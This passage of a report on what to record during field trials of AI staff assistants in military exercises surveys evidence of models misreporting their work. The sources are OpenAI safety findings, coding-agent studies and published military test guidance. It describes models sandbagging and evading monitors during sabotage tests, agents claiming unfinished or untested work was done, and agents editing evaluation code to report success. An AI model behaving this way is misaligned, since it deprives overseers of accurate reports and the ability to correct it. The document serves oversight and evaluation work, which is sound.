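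The same tests also produced the opposite mistake. GPT-5.5 sometimes considered an option in its trace and apparently rejected it, and the second model wrongly concluded that the option had shaped the answer. Even so, OpenAI found that monitors that could read the traces did substantially better than monitors that could see only the model's actions and final outputs.

Reasoning traces may be becoming a weaker source of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader can infer less about its conduct from its reasoning. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected by OpenAI's internal monitors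 during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI added that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Fortune (2026) reported that a change in the model's design means part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist and several colleagues criticised the publication that first reported the change for causing undue alarm.

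A trace that mentions the time-out is therefore good evidence that the model processed the message, but a trace that omits it is weak evidence that the model overlooked it, and weaker still for a model like Astra. Analysts should base the finding that the report was false on the tool records, which do not depend on what the model wrote.

Less informative traces also make models harder to compare. If analysts find misreports only by reading traces, a model whose traces show less will look more honest than it is.

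### How often models misreport in real use

In its deception check on GPT-5, OpenAI used reasoning traces to estimate how often responses misrepresented the model's reasoning or the actions it had taken. It ran an automated monitor over the traces from a large set of conversations chosen to represent ordinary use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. A customer with only the answers could not have repeated the measurement, because it required the traces.

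The monitor caught 84% of the deceptive conversations in a separate set of examples, and 81% of its flags were correct. Deception was probably more common in that set than in ordinary use, so a smaller share of the flags on ordinary conversations would probably be correct. The count also includes fairly minor matters, such as failing to cite sources when the system prompt required it.

The research lab Transluce investigated a version of o3 before the model's release in April 2025. Smyth and colleagues list its account among the investigations that confirmed agents claiming actions they never took. They also report OpenAI's explanation that the graders used in training had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

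OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. In some of these tasks, which were much like the transport query, OpenAI had disabled the tools or made them return error codes. In tests with broken browsing tools, o3 gave deceptive responses 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge a missing search tool ten times as often as Astra did.

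The improvement on broken tools may not extend to long, tedious work. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI introduced this training, and Smyth and colleagues found them misleading in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. In those reviews, the agents stopped reading early even though no tool was broken. A staff that tests how an assistant handles a time-out may therefore not learn whether it will be as candid about having skimmed 40 reports.

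*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real work. It covers 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, from 1,639 projects. The developers had published the logs or agreed to their publication, and the logs contained the developers' messages, the agents' replies and traces of tool calls. GPT-5.4 searched each session for times when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation didn't support. Of the 16,118 that remained, 22.58% (about 3,640) involved an agent misreporting its own work. Typically the agent said something was finished or tested, and the developer replied that it still failed.

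The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. The study also leaves out any false report that the developer didn't notice or didn't mention. Developers can often catch a false claim by running the program, but the captain in the trial has no quick way to tell whether someone checked the transport database. If a study of a headquarters relied on complaints, it would therefore miss more false reports.

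In about 48% of the self-reporting cases, the researchers could not tell from the log why the agent had misreported. They call for richer records, such as snapshots of the project's state. They may also have removed some evidence themselves when they shortened long agent turns to between 500 and 5,000 characters, keeping only the beginning and end.

Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting grew as a share of all complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. Complaints per user message fell over the same period, so the larger share doesn't show that misreporting itself became more common.

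The denominator matters just as much in the invented trial. Suppose the 80 false reports among its 80,000 exchanges all concern failed tool calls, and that 2,000 exchanges contained such a failure. The assistant then misreported in 0.1% of all exchanges, but in 4% of those where it had a failure to disclose, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 5% if the exchanges are independent. The 4% is the better measure of its disposition, and would still be useful if the next exercise ran on a less reliable network. To calculate it, analysts also need records of the 1,920 exchanges in which the assistant disclosed the failure properly, and nobody would have had reason to complain about those.

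## What has to be recorded during the trial?

A rate like that 4% depends partly on exchanges that gave nobody reason to complain, so recording has to cover every operator from the first day.

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs (everything the system receives before it acts), execution (its loop of reasoning, tool calls and results) and outputs (its final answer and the grading of that answer). How much an analyst needs depends on the question. Someone looking for signs of skill may need only the execution, while someone who suspects cheating also needs the full instructions. In a field trial most questions come up afterwards, so the staff can't safely leave anything out. They also have to record what the operators did with the answers, which is rarely necessary in automated tests.

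### The input as the model received it

Chat software commonly saves only the user's messages and the model's replies. For the logistics officer's question about depots, it would save seven of the fifteen thousand words in the model's input.

The rest is hard to recover afterwards because, as Kirgis and colleagues warn, no single party has all of it. In a headquarters, the unit might write the standing instructions, a contractor's scaffold might add search results and cut old messages, and the company hosting the model might add its own instructions.

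These layers can conflict. In one evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the prompt from the benchmark (the set of tasks) instructed the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. An analyst who had only the benchmark's prompt could have mistaken the result for plain disobedience.

The best time to copy the input is just before it is sent to the model, after the scaffold has finished adding and cutting text. This copy will still lack anything the provider adds on its own servers, so the staff should try to obtain those additions before the trial starts.

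The system prompt has to be recorded, because without it analysts can't tell a model's disposition from an instruction it was following. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives an example from May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In a headquarters, a system prompt line such as "always support the commander's intent" could make an assistant look sycophantic when it was following instructions.

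The record also needs the text of each retrieved passage, because a title doesn't show what the model received. A search tool may find a twelve-page engineer report on a bridge and pass on only two paragraphs, neither of which mentions the weight limit. If the log contains only the report's title, an analyst will probably conclude that the model ignored the limit.

Tool descriptions are easy to forget to record because they rarely change. The model relies on them to know what each tool does, and a bad one can lead it to make a false statement. If the transport database is described as having "live figures" but updates once a day, the assistant may in good faith report yesterday's figure as current.

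Finally, the full input shows whether the model had any sign that it was in a test. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a set of tests called AgentHarm, in which error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered only later that this had revealed the evaluation to the model. The signs are more obvious in a military exercise, where messages usually carry the word "EXERCISE". If an assistant reports failures more honestly when that word is in its input, the trial will make it seem more honest than it would be in real operations. Analysts can look for this difference only if they have full inputs both with and without the word.

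### Outputs, reasoning and tool calls

The log should contain every answer the model produced, including those the operator discarded. Suppose a major who prefers the northern route asks which route to use, and presses "regenerate" until the fourth answer recommends it. If the software kept only that answer, the model would appear to have agreed with him at once, when it had disagreed three times.

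The record must also include why each answer ended. A model may stop because it has finished or reached a length limit. If the limit cut off a closing sentence about a failed query, the officer received a misleading answer even though the model was in the middle of disclosing the failure.

The log should record whether the provider supplied the full reasoning trace, a summary or nothing. Otherwise an analyst may mistake an unavailable trace for an empty one and conclude that the model answered without reasoning about the failure.

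Tool calls need the most detail. According to Kirgis and colleagues, tool errors account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. The log should include each call's arguments, because they show what the model asked for. If the captain asked about 2nd Battalion and the model queried 2nd Brigade, the tool returns accurate figures for the wrong unit, and the result alone may not reveal the mistake. The log should hold the result both as the tool returned it and as the wrapper passed it to the model, because a wrapper can lose an error. It should also include the start and end times, the full error message and any automatic retries.

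Ezell and colleagues would add the state of the tool before, during and after the call, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The military equivalent might be a movement table that the assistant can edit. If the assistant writes that it has moved a convoy to 0600, copies of the table from before and after the call show whether that entry changed and whether anything else did. They would also record how the agent gained access to each tool. Without that, analysts can't tell whether a query failed because the network was down or because the captain's account had no permission to run it.

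### Configuration

A product's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Ezell and colleagues give the example of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, and say the cause of the sycophancy was not obvious even to OpenAI. If a supplier made such an update on the fourth day of the invented ten-day trial, the trial would cover two different assistants, and an average over all 80,000 exchanges would not accurately describe either of them. The software should therefore record the configuration with every exchange, instead of only once at the start.

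| Item | Question that analysts can't answer without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, both the one requested and the one that answered | Did behaviour change because the supplier changed the model or sent the request to another one? |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each token) and seed (the number that starts the random process) | How much could two answers to the same input differ by chance? |
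| Scaffold version and list of changes | Did the software start cutting the conversation history earlier? |
| Versions of tools and wrappers | Did error messages stop reaching the model after an update? |
| Retrieval index, with a dated copy of the documents behind it | Could the search have found the engineer report at that hour? |
| Safety filters and their decisions | Did the model decline to answer, or did a filter remove its answer? |
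| Account settings for each operator | Did colonels and captains have the same tools and instructions? |

The first row has two versions because a service may answer a request for one model using another. An analyst who assumed the requested model had answered could attribute one model's behaviour to another.

### The state of the scenario

Exercise control should keep a timestamped record of the true state of the exercise, such as how many trucks the battalion has, separate from what the reports and databases contained. Suppose a depot issues all its fuel at 0200, but the situation report showing this comes out at 0600. An assistant that describes the depot as full at 0500 is wrong, but its answer matches everything it could have read. An assistant that does so at 0700 may have overlooked the report. Analysts couldn't distinguish these two errors using only a daily list of correct answers.

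Exercise control should also log each event it deliberately introduces, such as a forged report or a network outage, and each change it makes to the scenario during the exercise. If somebody resets the fuel stocks at noon to keep the exercise on schedule, an accurate answer the model gave at 1155 will later look wrong unless the reset was logged.

The people who mark the assistant's work should record what they had in front of them, what standard they applied and what they decided. Analysts can correct a mark later only if they know the reasons for it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping the same records for automated graders, because grading can produce misleading scores. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline customer-service test: nine had answer keys that conflicted with company policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. After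 they removed those tasks, the average rate at which 13 models succeeded in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Exercise control's answer key will also contain mistakes, probably more of them, because a small staff writes it under time pressure.

### Clocks and identifiers

Conclusions about misreporting often depend on the order of events. Suppose the document store dates the arrival of a new transport report to 09:14:20, and the scaffold dates the assistant's answer to 09:14:49. The assistant appears to have had the report for 29 seconds before answering. But if the document store's clock is a minute slow, the report arrived at 09:15:20, after the answer. All the machines should take their time from one source, and the staff should check and record the differences between them at least daily. If the scenario has its own clock, for example because the exercise jumps from one evening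 to the next morning, each record needs both the real time and the scenario time.

The scaffold should give each exchange an identifier and pass it to the databases, the screen software and the observers' notes, because times alone can't connect the records. The invented trial has 8,000 exchanges in a ten-hour working day, or about 13 a minute, many of them with several queries to the same few databases. Two captains may ask about the same depot within seconds of each other. Ezell and colleagues recommend timestamps, anonymised identifiers for users and sessions, and an identifier for the model or component behind each entry. Each operator should have an anonymous code, recorded with his rank and role, so that analysts can group his exchanges. They need to do this when a few stubborn officers account for most of the wrong opinions.

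The identifier should stay attached to the text when an officer copies it elsewhere. Otherwise analysts may find a false statement in the assistant's answer and have no way to tell whether it ended up in an order.

### What the operator did

Published logging schemes focus on the software, so the advice here on operators and observers is based on reasoning about what analysts would need rather than on tested practice.

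The first thing to record is what the officer's screen showed, which may differ from what the model wrote. An interface might display the first few lines of a long answer and hide the rest behind a button, or put a green tick beside an answer whose sources nobody has checked. If the assistant disclosed a failed query in a hidden paragraph, it reported honestly, but the display kept the officer from seeing the report. The log should include the interface version, the displayed text, and each panel the officer opened or closed. Occasional screenshots help confirm these entries.

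The software should record acceptance through concrete actions, such as copying a sentence, sending a draft or entering a figure in a table. An "accept" button would produce tidy data, but few officers will press it if they can just copy the text. When the software records no such action, the right label is "unknown", because the officer may have read the answer and acted on it by telephone. Counting all these cases as rejections would overstate how sceptical the officers were.

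The log should record edits as text differences, which list the words an operator added and removed, like tracked changes in a word processor, so that analysts can see who wrote what. Suppose the assistant writes "18 trucks, according to yesterday's report" and the captain shortens this to "18 trucks". Anyone who reads only the order will blame the assistant for leaving out the caveat that the captain deleted. Frequent deletions like this might also mean that the assistant attaches warnings to everything, so that officers have stopped reading them.

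A log of source checks records whether the operator opened the cited document, ran his own query or asked another cell. Analysts need it to explain why some false reports were discovered and others weren't. Opening a document doesn't prove that anyone read it, and an experienced officer may leave it closed because he read it an hour ago.

The time between when an answer appears and when the operator acts on it gives a rough limit on how much of it he could have read. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 600-word answer takes two and a half minutes, so an operator who forwards it after ten seconds hasn't read it all. A long delay is weaker evidence that he did read it, since he may have been doing something else.

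When an operator overrides a recommendation, the record should include what he chose instead and, if he is willing, a brief reason. Analysts need to know his choice so they can compare it with exercise control's ground truth and work out whether the override was an improvement. If the assistant then changes its advice, they can tell from his reason whether it had new evidence or only an objection.

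Much of a headquarters' business is never typed. A colonel may tell a major in the corridor that he wants the northern route, and the major may ask the assistant for "routes to the objective, north preferred". The preference would appear in the log as the major's, and an analyst comparing colonels with majors would put the exchange in the wrong group. Telephone calls, radio, other chat systems and notes on a whiteboard can also contain the reason for a decision. The staff can export the logs of other chat systems and the times of telephone calls. Recording speech is more intrusive and raises questions of consent, so most of this information will have to come from people.

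### Observers, interviews and the effect of being recorded

Ten observers, each watching one operator at a time, would cover 5% of the operators in the invented trial. They would witness about 4,000 exchanges but only about four of the 80 false reports. Four reports are far too few to measure how often the assistant misreports, but 4,000 exchanges are enough to find out how much the software misses. If observers see officers consult somebody by voice before 30% of decisions, analysts can assume a similar share elsewhere, provided the staff assigned the observers at random rather than sending them to the busiest desks.

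An observer's note should have a time, an exchange identifier where possible, and a description of what happened. For example, the observer should write "Captain phoned the transport cell for two minutes, then changed 18 to 11" rather than "Captain distrusted the assistant", which is an interpretation that an analyst can't check.

Short interviews can recover what an operator understood, which no software records. They work best on the same day, with the exchange on the screen and a narrow question. "What did you think 'checked' meant here?" will produce a better answer than "Did you trust the assistant?" The interviewer should ask before revealing whether the assistant was right, since people who learn that an answer was false tend to remember having doubted it. Interviews should cover a random selection of ordinary exchanges as well as the suspicious ones. Otherwise operators will soon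 learn that an interview means something went wrong.

Recording can change what people do. Dubois and colleagues include users' awareness of being recorded among the things an analyst should know about a set of chat logs. An officer who knows that others will read his messages may check more sources, which would make operators look more careful than they usually are. He may also complain by telephone instead, or keep half-formed opinions to himself. Withholding opinions would leave fewer from which to estimate sycophancy, and those that remained might be the ones officers felt surest of.

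The log still shows how the model responded to the inputs it received, but the mix of inputs may differ from ordinary use, so a rate measured in the trial may not apply there. People probably forget about software recording after a day or two, but not about an observer at the next desk. The staff can test this by comparing shifts with and without an observer, and the first two days with the rest. They should also file a copy of the notice that told participants what the trial would record.

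### One complete record

The table shows how the captain's question about moving 2nd Battalion might look in such a record. The record would store the long texts in full with each entry.

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Exchange D5-02587; operator P-081, a captain in logistics; scenario day 5 |
| Input | System prompt, 14 earlier messages, three tool descriptions, yesterday's situation report (which lists 18 trucks) and the captain's request; a full copy for each of four steps |
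| Tool calls | Fuel: sent 09:14:06, figures returned 09:14:07. Ammunition: sent 09:14:09, figures returned 09:14:10. Transport: sent 09:14:12, time-out at 09:14:42, no data; the wrapper passed the error to the model |
| Reasoning trace | Full text: "Transport query timed out. Yesterday's report has 18, use that." |
| Output | "I checked all three databases. The battalion has the fuel and ammunition it needs, and 18 trucks are available." Finished normally at 09:14:49 |
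| Configuration | Model, scaffold and wrapper versions; temperature 0.7, no seed; retrieval index of 05:00 |
| Scenario state | 11 trucks available since 02:30; exercise control did not plan the time-out |
| Screen | Whole answer visible; panel with tool results closed |
| Operator decision | Opened no source. At 09:15:30 copied the last clause into the movement table and changed "18 trucks are available" to "18 trucks confirmed" |
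| Observer and interview | No observer present. At 18:00 the captain explained that he took "checked" to mean all three databases had answered |
| Integrity | Sequence number, hash of this record and hash of the one before |

The entry for the tool calls rules out an honest error, and the input shows where the 18 came from. The edit shows that the captain, not the assistant, wrote "confirmed". If the staff had kept only the movement table, analysts would have found a figure marked "confirmed" that was wrong by seven trucks, and would probably have blamed the assistant for the word. The chat alone would have made the assistant's answer look complete and helpful.

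### What published schemes cover

Ezell and colleagues propose the list that comes closest to this specification. They want developers and the organisations that run AI agents to be able to explain incidents in which an agent's use leads to harm. Their list covers activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about tools. They would store the complete inputs and outputs of every component by default, including the filters and the code that interprets the model's text. An incident report could contain a redacted selection, while the organisation kept the full log in case investigators asked for it.

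Their list doesn't include what a person did with an output. This is understandable for agents that act on their own, where the harm follows from the agent's action. But a staff assistant mostly affects events through an officer who copies its text, so a trial that followed their list exactly would stop recording before the answer had any effect.

Engineers who set up the logging are more likely to start from OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common names and formats for the data that software reports about its own operation. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, logging software should not capture instructions, user messages, model outputs, the arguments and results of tool calls, search queries or the list of retrieved documents unless somebody switches this on. The stated reasons are that such content is often large and sensitive.

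Under the default settings, the record of the captain's exchange would contain the names of the model and the three tools, the sampling settings, the number of tokens, the reason the answer ended and an error of type "timeout". Analysts could tell that one call had failed, but not what the captain had asked or that the assistant had claimed to have checked all three databases. A staff could therefore follow a recognised convention, collect ten days of data and still be unable to answer any questions about misreporting or sycophancy.

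Switching on content capture solves most of this. However, the conventions allow software to shorten messages, and for retrieved documents they specify little more than an identifier and a relevance score. The field for a tool's result is meant for successful calls. A failed call gets a short error type, which may not match the words the model received. Recording the full input for the next step would fill these gaps, so that is the most important setting to switch on for a trial. None of the fields for model and tool calls covers what the user did with an answer, so a staff would have to add its own.

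The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article published by a company that sells monitoring software, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. A trial should use one version for all ten days and record which one.

Formal standards are also on the way. *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC 24970) is in the final production steps before publication. It sets out requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. According to VDE, a German engineering association, a related European draft, EN 18229-1, covers among other things the events that an organisation using an AI system should monitor. Under the draft, organisations would identify the appropriate events through risk management.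 That works for hazards someone has anticipated, but it is a poor fit for a trial whose analysts may later have questions that nobody foresaw. Months afterwards, for example, they may want to know why the assistant agreed more readily with colonels, and nobody would have listed that as an event to log.

### Protecting the record

The assistant should not write the record of its own conduct. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents altered the code of their own evaluations to report success, and an assistant with permission to change files might be able to alter its log too. In a headquarters exercise, deliberate tampering is probably a smaller risk than a fault that corrupts both the assistant's work and the record of it. For example, if a wrapper turns a time-out into an empty list and the scaffold writes its log from the wrapper's output, the log will also contain an empty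 list, with no sign that anything went wrong.

A second record from a separate source would expose this. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that the organisation running an agent and the provider of a tool can each keep logs, and that combining these logs may help explain what happened. In the captain's case, the transport database's own log would show a query that ended without returning data, regardless of what the scaffold had stored.

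The staff can also put a gateway, a program that copies all traffic, between the scaffold and the model. The gateway captures the input exactly as the scaffold sent it. But as Wang points out, it misses searches, tool use and planning that take place inside the application. A trial therefore needs records from the gateway, the scaffold and the tools, all using the same exchange identifiers.

These records should go to append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Neither the assistant's account nor the contractor whose product is on trial should have access to it.

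Hashes make later changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. To protect the order of the records as well as their contents, the software can include each record's hash in the calculation of the next:

hash of record n = H(hash of record n − 1, contents of record n)

If somebody alters record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person who controlled the whole store could recalculate them all, so exercise control should copy the latest hash to a separate system or a notebook at the end of each day. That person would then have to change the copy too to hide a change to the fifth day's records. The method shows only that a record hasn't changed since the software stored it. If the wrapper had already lost the time-out, the entry would be wrong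 but its hash would still match.

Missing records threaten the statistics more than altered ones, because the losses are unlikely to be random. A network fault that makes a database query time out may also stop the query's record from reaching the store. Suppose such faults destroyed 500 of the 2,000 records of exchanges with failed tool calls, including 50 of the 80 that contained false reports. The surviving records would show 30 false reports in 1,500 exchanges, a rate of 2% instead of the true 4%.

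Sequence numbers reveal records missing from the middle of a log but not from the end of a day, so the software should also write a closing entry with the day's total number of records. If it writes a short entry every minute, even when nobody is using the assistant, analysts can tell a quiet period from a failed recorder. Comparing the query counts in the scaffold's log and the database's log can catch losses that affected only one of them.

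Analysts who know how many exchanges are missing can at least set limits on the misreporting rate. With 500 exchanges missing, the rate for all 2,000 must lie between 1.5%, if none of the lost exchanges contained a false report, and 26.5%, if every one did. Analysts who didn't know about the gap would have reported a much narrower range of 2%, give or take about one percentage point.

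## What do military tests record now, and what do they leave out?

The US military has detailed rules for testing AI, but its manual for operational tests of AI systems doesn't apply to language models. Operational tests resemble field trials more than any other official test does, because typical users work with the system under realistic conditions.

### The rules for operational tests

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024. It directs testers to judge whether an AI system is effective, suitable for use in service, able to survive attack and, where relevant, lethal. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. A staff assistant built on a language model is generative AI, so the manual doesn't cover it. The department opened GenAI.mil a year after the manual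 took effect.

Testers who have to evaluate an assistant may still borrow from the manual. The manual requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, which suit programs that sort things into classes. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are right. To illustrate the other two, suppose a program searches drone pictures containing 200 tanks and marks 180 objects as tanks, of which 160 are tanks. Its precision, the share of marked objects that are tanks, is 160/180, or 89%. Its recall, the share of the tanks that it found, is 160/200, or 80%.

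An accuracy score for each refuelling plan would not separate Run A from Run B, because the two plans were identical.

Other provisions come closer to covering dispositions. Testers must evaluate how often the system performs unintended tasks, whether users can predict and interpret its actions, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. They must also document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment. This last requirement would probably cover an assistant that sent a movement order nobody had requested. It would rarely cover an assistant that falsely reported "I checked all three databases", because the captain reading the report would see nothing unexpected. A file of unexpected outcomes also leaves out the ordinary cases, which analysts need to calculate how often a behaviour occurs.

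Two provisions come closest to requiring logs. Test plans must identify how the inputs and outputs of AI components have changed over time, using versions of the data and models. Testers must also collect the data needed to determine whether the system can use its sensors or data feeds, process the associated logic and carry out relevant tasks. A tester could reasonably cite the second provision to justify storing an assistant's full inputs and tool results, but could also satisfy it by recording just a score for each task. For general data management, the manual refers testers to DoD Instruction 5000.98, which may add duties.

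The manual excludes generative AI, but it lists hallucinations among the problems that test plans must allow for. It defines a hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source the system received. Checking whether a summary is faithful to its source requires a copy of that source, so an updated manual could use this definition to justify a requirement to keep full inputs.

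### Cognitive instrumentation

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) contains the closest official idea to a record of dispositions. It is for people who test systems that act without continuous human control, such as underwater drones. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still building and improving a system.

The guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means building recording tools into a system so that testers can find out why it acted as it did. The tools record sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its surroundings and the steps that led to its decisions. Testers can then change the conditions and observe how the system responds.

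If an underwater drone turns back halfway through a mission, the record might show that a faulty sonar reported an obstacle, or that the sonar worked and the planning software chose the wrong route. When an error message is missing from a staff assistant's output, analysts similarly have to determine whether the model left it out or the software around the model lost it.

Much of the method would also work for an assistant. The assistant's assembled input corresponds to the drone's sensor readings, and its tool calls correspond to some of the drone's actions. The drone's internal representation is harder to match. A drone's planner may use a stored map directly, so a copy of the map shows what information the planner had, whereas a language model's reasoning trace is a less reliable guide to what influenced its answer.

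The guidebook also recommends a test interface that logs the system's performance, its interactions with people and the operators' workload. However, it excludes business systems and "human decision aids that do not physically act". A staff assistant that drafts text and queries databases is such an aid. The stated reasons for the limited scope are to serve the intended readers and keep the document short, so the exclusion doesn't imply that decision aids can do without this kind of record.

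Cognitive instrumentation is recommended but not required, even for drones. The guidebook describes the method as emerging and warns that it adds complexity, needs costly engineering and may produce more data than testers can handle. It also says that resources for the method are "lacking" and refers readers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI. A test team using the method would have to develop most of the tools itself.

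### Guidance on AI and generative AI

Most of the other guidance comes from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In February 2024 the office hired Scale AI for a year to develop a framework for testing language models. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the framework would measure performance, offer real-time feedback for military users and include test sets for tasks such as organising the findings of after-action reports.

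Three months later, CDAO (2024) announced a set of test frameworks for AI in general. Separate frameworks cover the model, the people who use it, its integration with other systems and its operational use. A team could easily sort a field trial's records under these headings, with inputs and outputs under the model and operator decisions under human use.

The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) directs units to test these tools in a controlled environment. The tests should address how a model can give different answers to the same input. The memo also calls for transparency about outputs "as required", which can include where data came from, what the training data were and which components use generative AI. This information describes the system in general, so an analyst would still need the log to find out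 what the system did at a given moment in a trial.

In December 2024, CDAO (2024) published a summary of the work of Task Force Lima, the department's study group on generative AI. The summary recommended placing test teams inside pilot projects. This is probably the most useful recommendation for a field trial, because a team that joins at the start can set up the recording before the first exchange. In the same month, CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) introduced assessments and tools to help project leaders manage the risks of generative AI.

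An older instruction, from 2020, describes a trial much like the invented one. It requires test plans to have real operators work through whole scenarios in a controlled environment, so that testers can collect "human-system interface data" (extracts in Department of Defense, 2023). That term could cover the full text of every exchange, or only measurements such as how long an officer took to find a button.

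The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental tests, lists "calibrated trust" among the things to test. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its reliability justifies. Suppose officers accept 90% of an assistant's correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones. They can barely tell the two apart, even if they describe their trust as moderate and sensible. To calculate those percentages, testers need to know which answers each officer accepted and which answers were correct.

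### Security audit logs

Military networks normally keep security audit logs, which record who did something, when, from which machine, what kind of event it was and whether it succeeded. Security staff use these logs to find intruders and people who open files they shouldn't, so the logs may not cover everything needed to analyse a trial.

For the captain's question about moving 2nd Battalion, the log might show that his account sent the assistant a message at 09:14, and that the assistant's account sent the transport database a request at 09:14:12, which failed. Like a record made under OpenTelemetry's default settings, the log would not include the text of any message or request.

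Leaving out the text makes sense for a security log. An investigator who suspects that someone stole a document needs to know which account opened it, and rarely needs another copy. A log that copied every file and message would itself be a tempting target for thieves.

Audit logs still provide a second record of failed queries, and they may show that an officer opened an engineer report before accepting the assistant's answer. But if the assistant uses one shared account for every database request, the audit log can't connect a failed query to the captain who caused it, so the exchange identifier has to make that connection.

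Usage counts have the same limit. The War Department reported tens of millions of prompts for GenAI.mil, but that figure doesn't show whether the text of the prompts still exists, because a program can count prompts without saving them.

### What the Air Force measured in its DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published some results from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments that tested planning tools with military operators. The official accounts don't identify which tools used language models, so the experiments are only a partial guide to trials of staff assistants.

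In DASH 2, in 2025, six industry teams and one Air Force team built tools to help operators choose the best weapon for an identified target. Henley's article from an Air Force public affairs office, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that testers compared the speed, quantity and quality of work by people alone and by people using the tools. The software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as humans. An Air Force research unit also collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork with the tools.

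A two-star general later told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also quotes him as saying that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software was about 400 times faster. That figure matches the time per plan, which was about 0.8 seconds for the software and 320 seconds for the operators. The software produced its full set of ten plans about 120 times faster than the operators produced their set of three.

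*Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, a Militarnyi article relaying Breaking Defense's reporting, describes the errors as subtle. In one example, the software failed to choose the right sensor for the weather. The published accounts do not cover whether the tool had received the weather report, so an analyst cannot tell whether it overlooked or misused the information or whether the fault lay in how people or software had supplied its data. They also leave out whether the tool's output indicated to the operator that it had taken the weather into account, which would make such an error more dangerous.

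DASH 3 brought in Canadian and British operators and moved on to longer plans, such as moving aircraft to another base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the plans from the best tools were viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of those plans were viable. These figures compare the best tools with typical human performance, so they are less informative about an average tool. The article doesn't explain how the judges decided which plans were viable.

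The organisers also monitored the outputs for hallucinations and found none. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. The article on DASH 3 describes hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, yet some plans from the best tools were not viable. The organisers must have either used a narrower definition in practice or counted unworkable plans separately.

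Observing no hallucinations is stronger evidence when people have checked more outputs, but Henley doesn't report how many they checked. If checkers examine *n* independent outputs and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 outputs, that limit is 1%, which would mean 800 bad answers in the invented trial's 80,000 exchanges. Checking many outputs is slow. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, one person would have needed nearly 17 hours to check one company's solutions.

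DASH 3 may not have tested whether the tools had overcome the earlier weather problem. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. That tests whether a tool can change a plan, not whether it can choose a sensor that works through cloud. Only a record of what staff announced, and when, would show which skill was tested in a particular plan.

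Henley also reports that operators' trust grew during DASH 3. One initially sceptical lieutenant called some outputs "80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation. Her trust may well have been justified, since she seems to have known that the plans needed work. But an assistant that agreed with its users would probably gain trust too, as OpenAI's experience with user ratings suggests. Analysts would need to know which suggestions the operators accepted, and whether those suggestions were right, to distinguish the two explanations.

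### What auditors found about monitoring

A system may change after its tests, so the military could learn more by continuing to record its behaviour in service. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review that touched on such monitoring. The GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about ten selected uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

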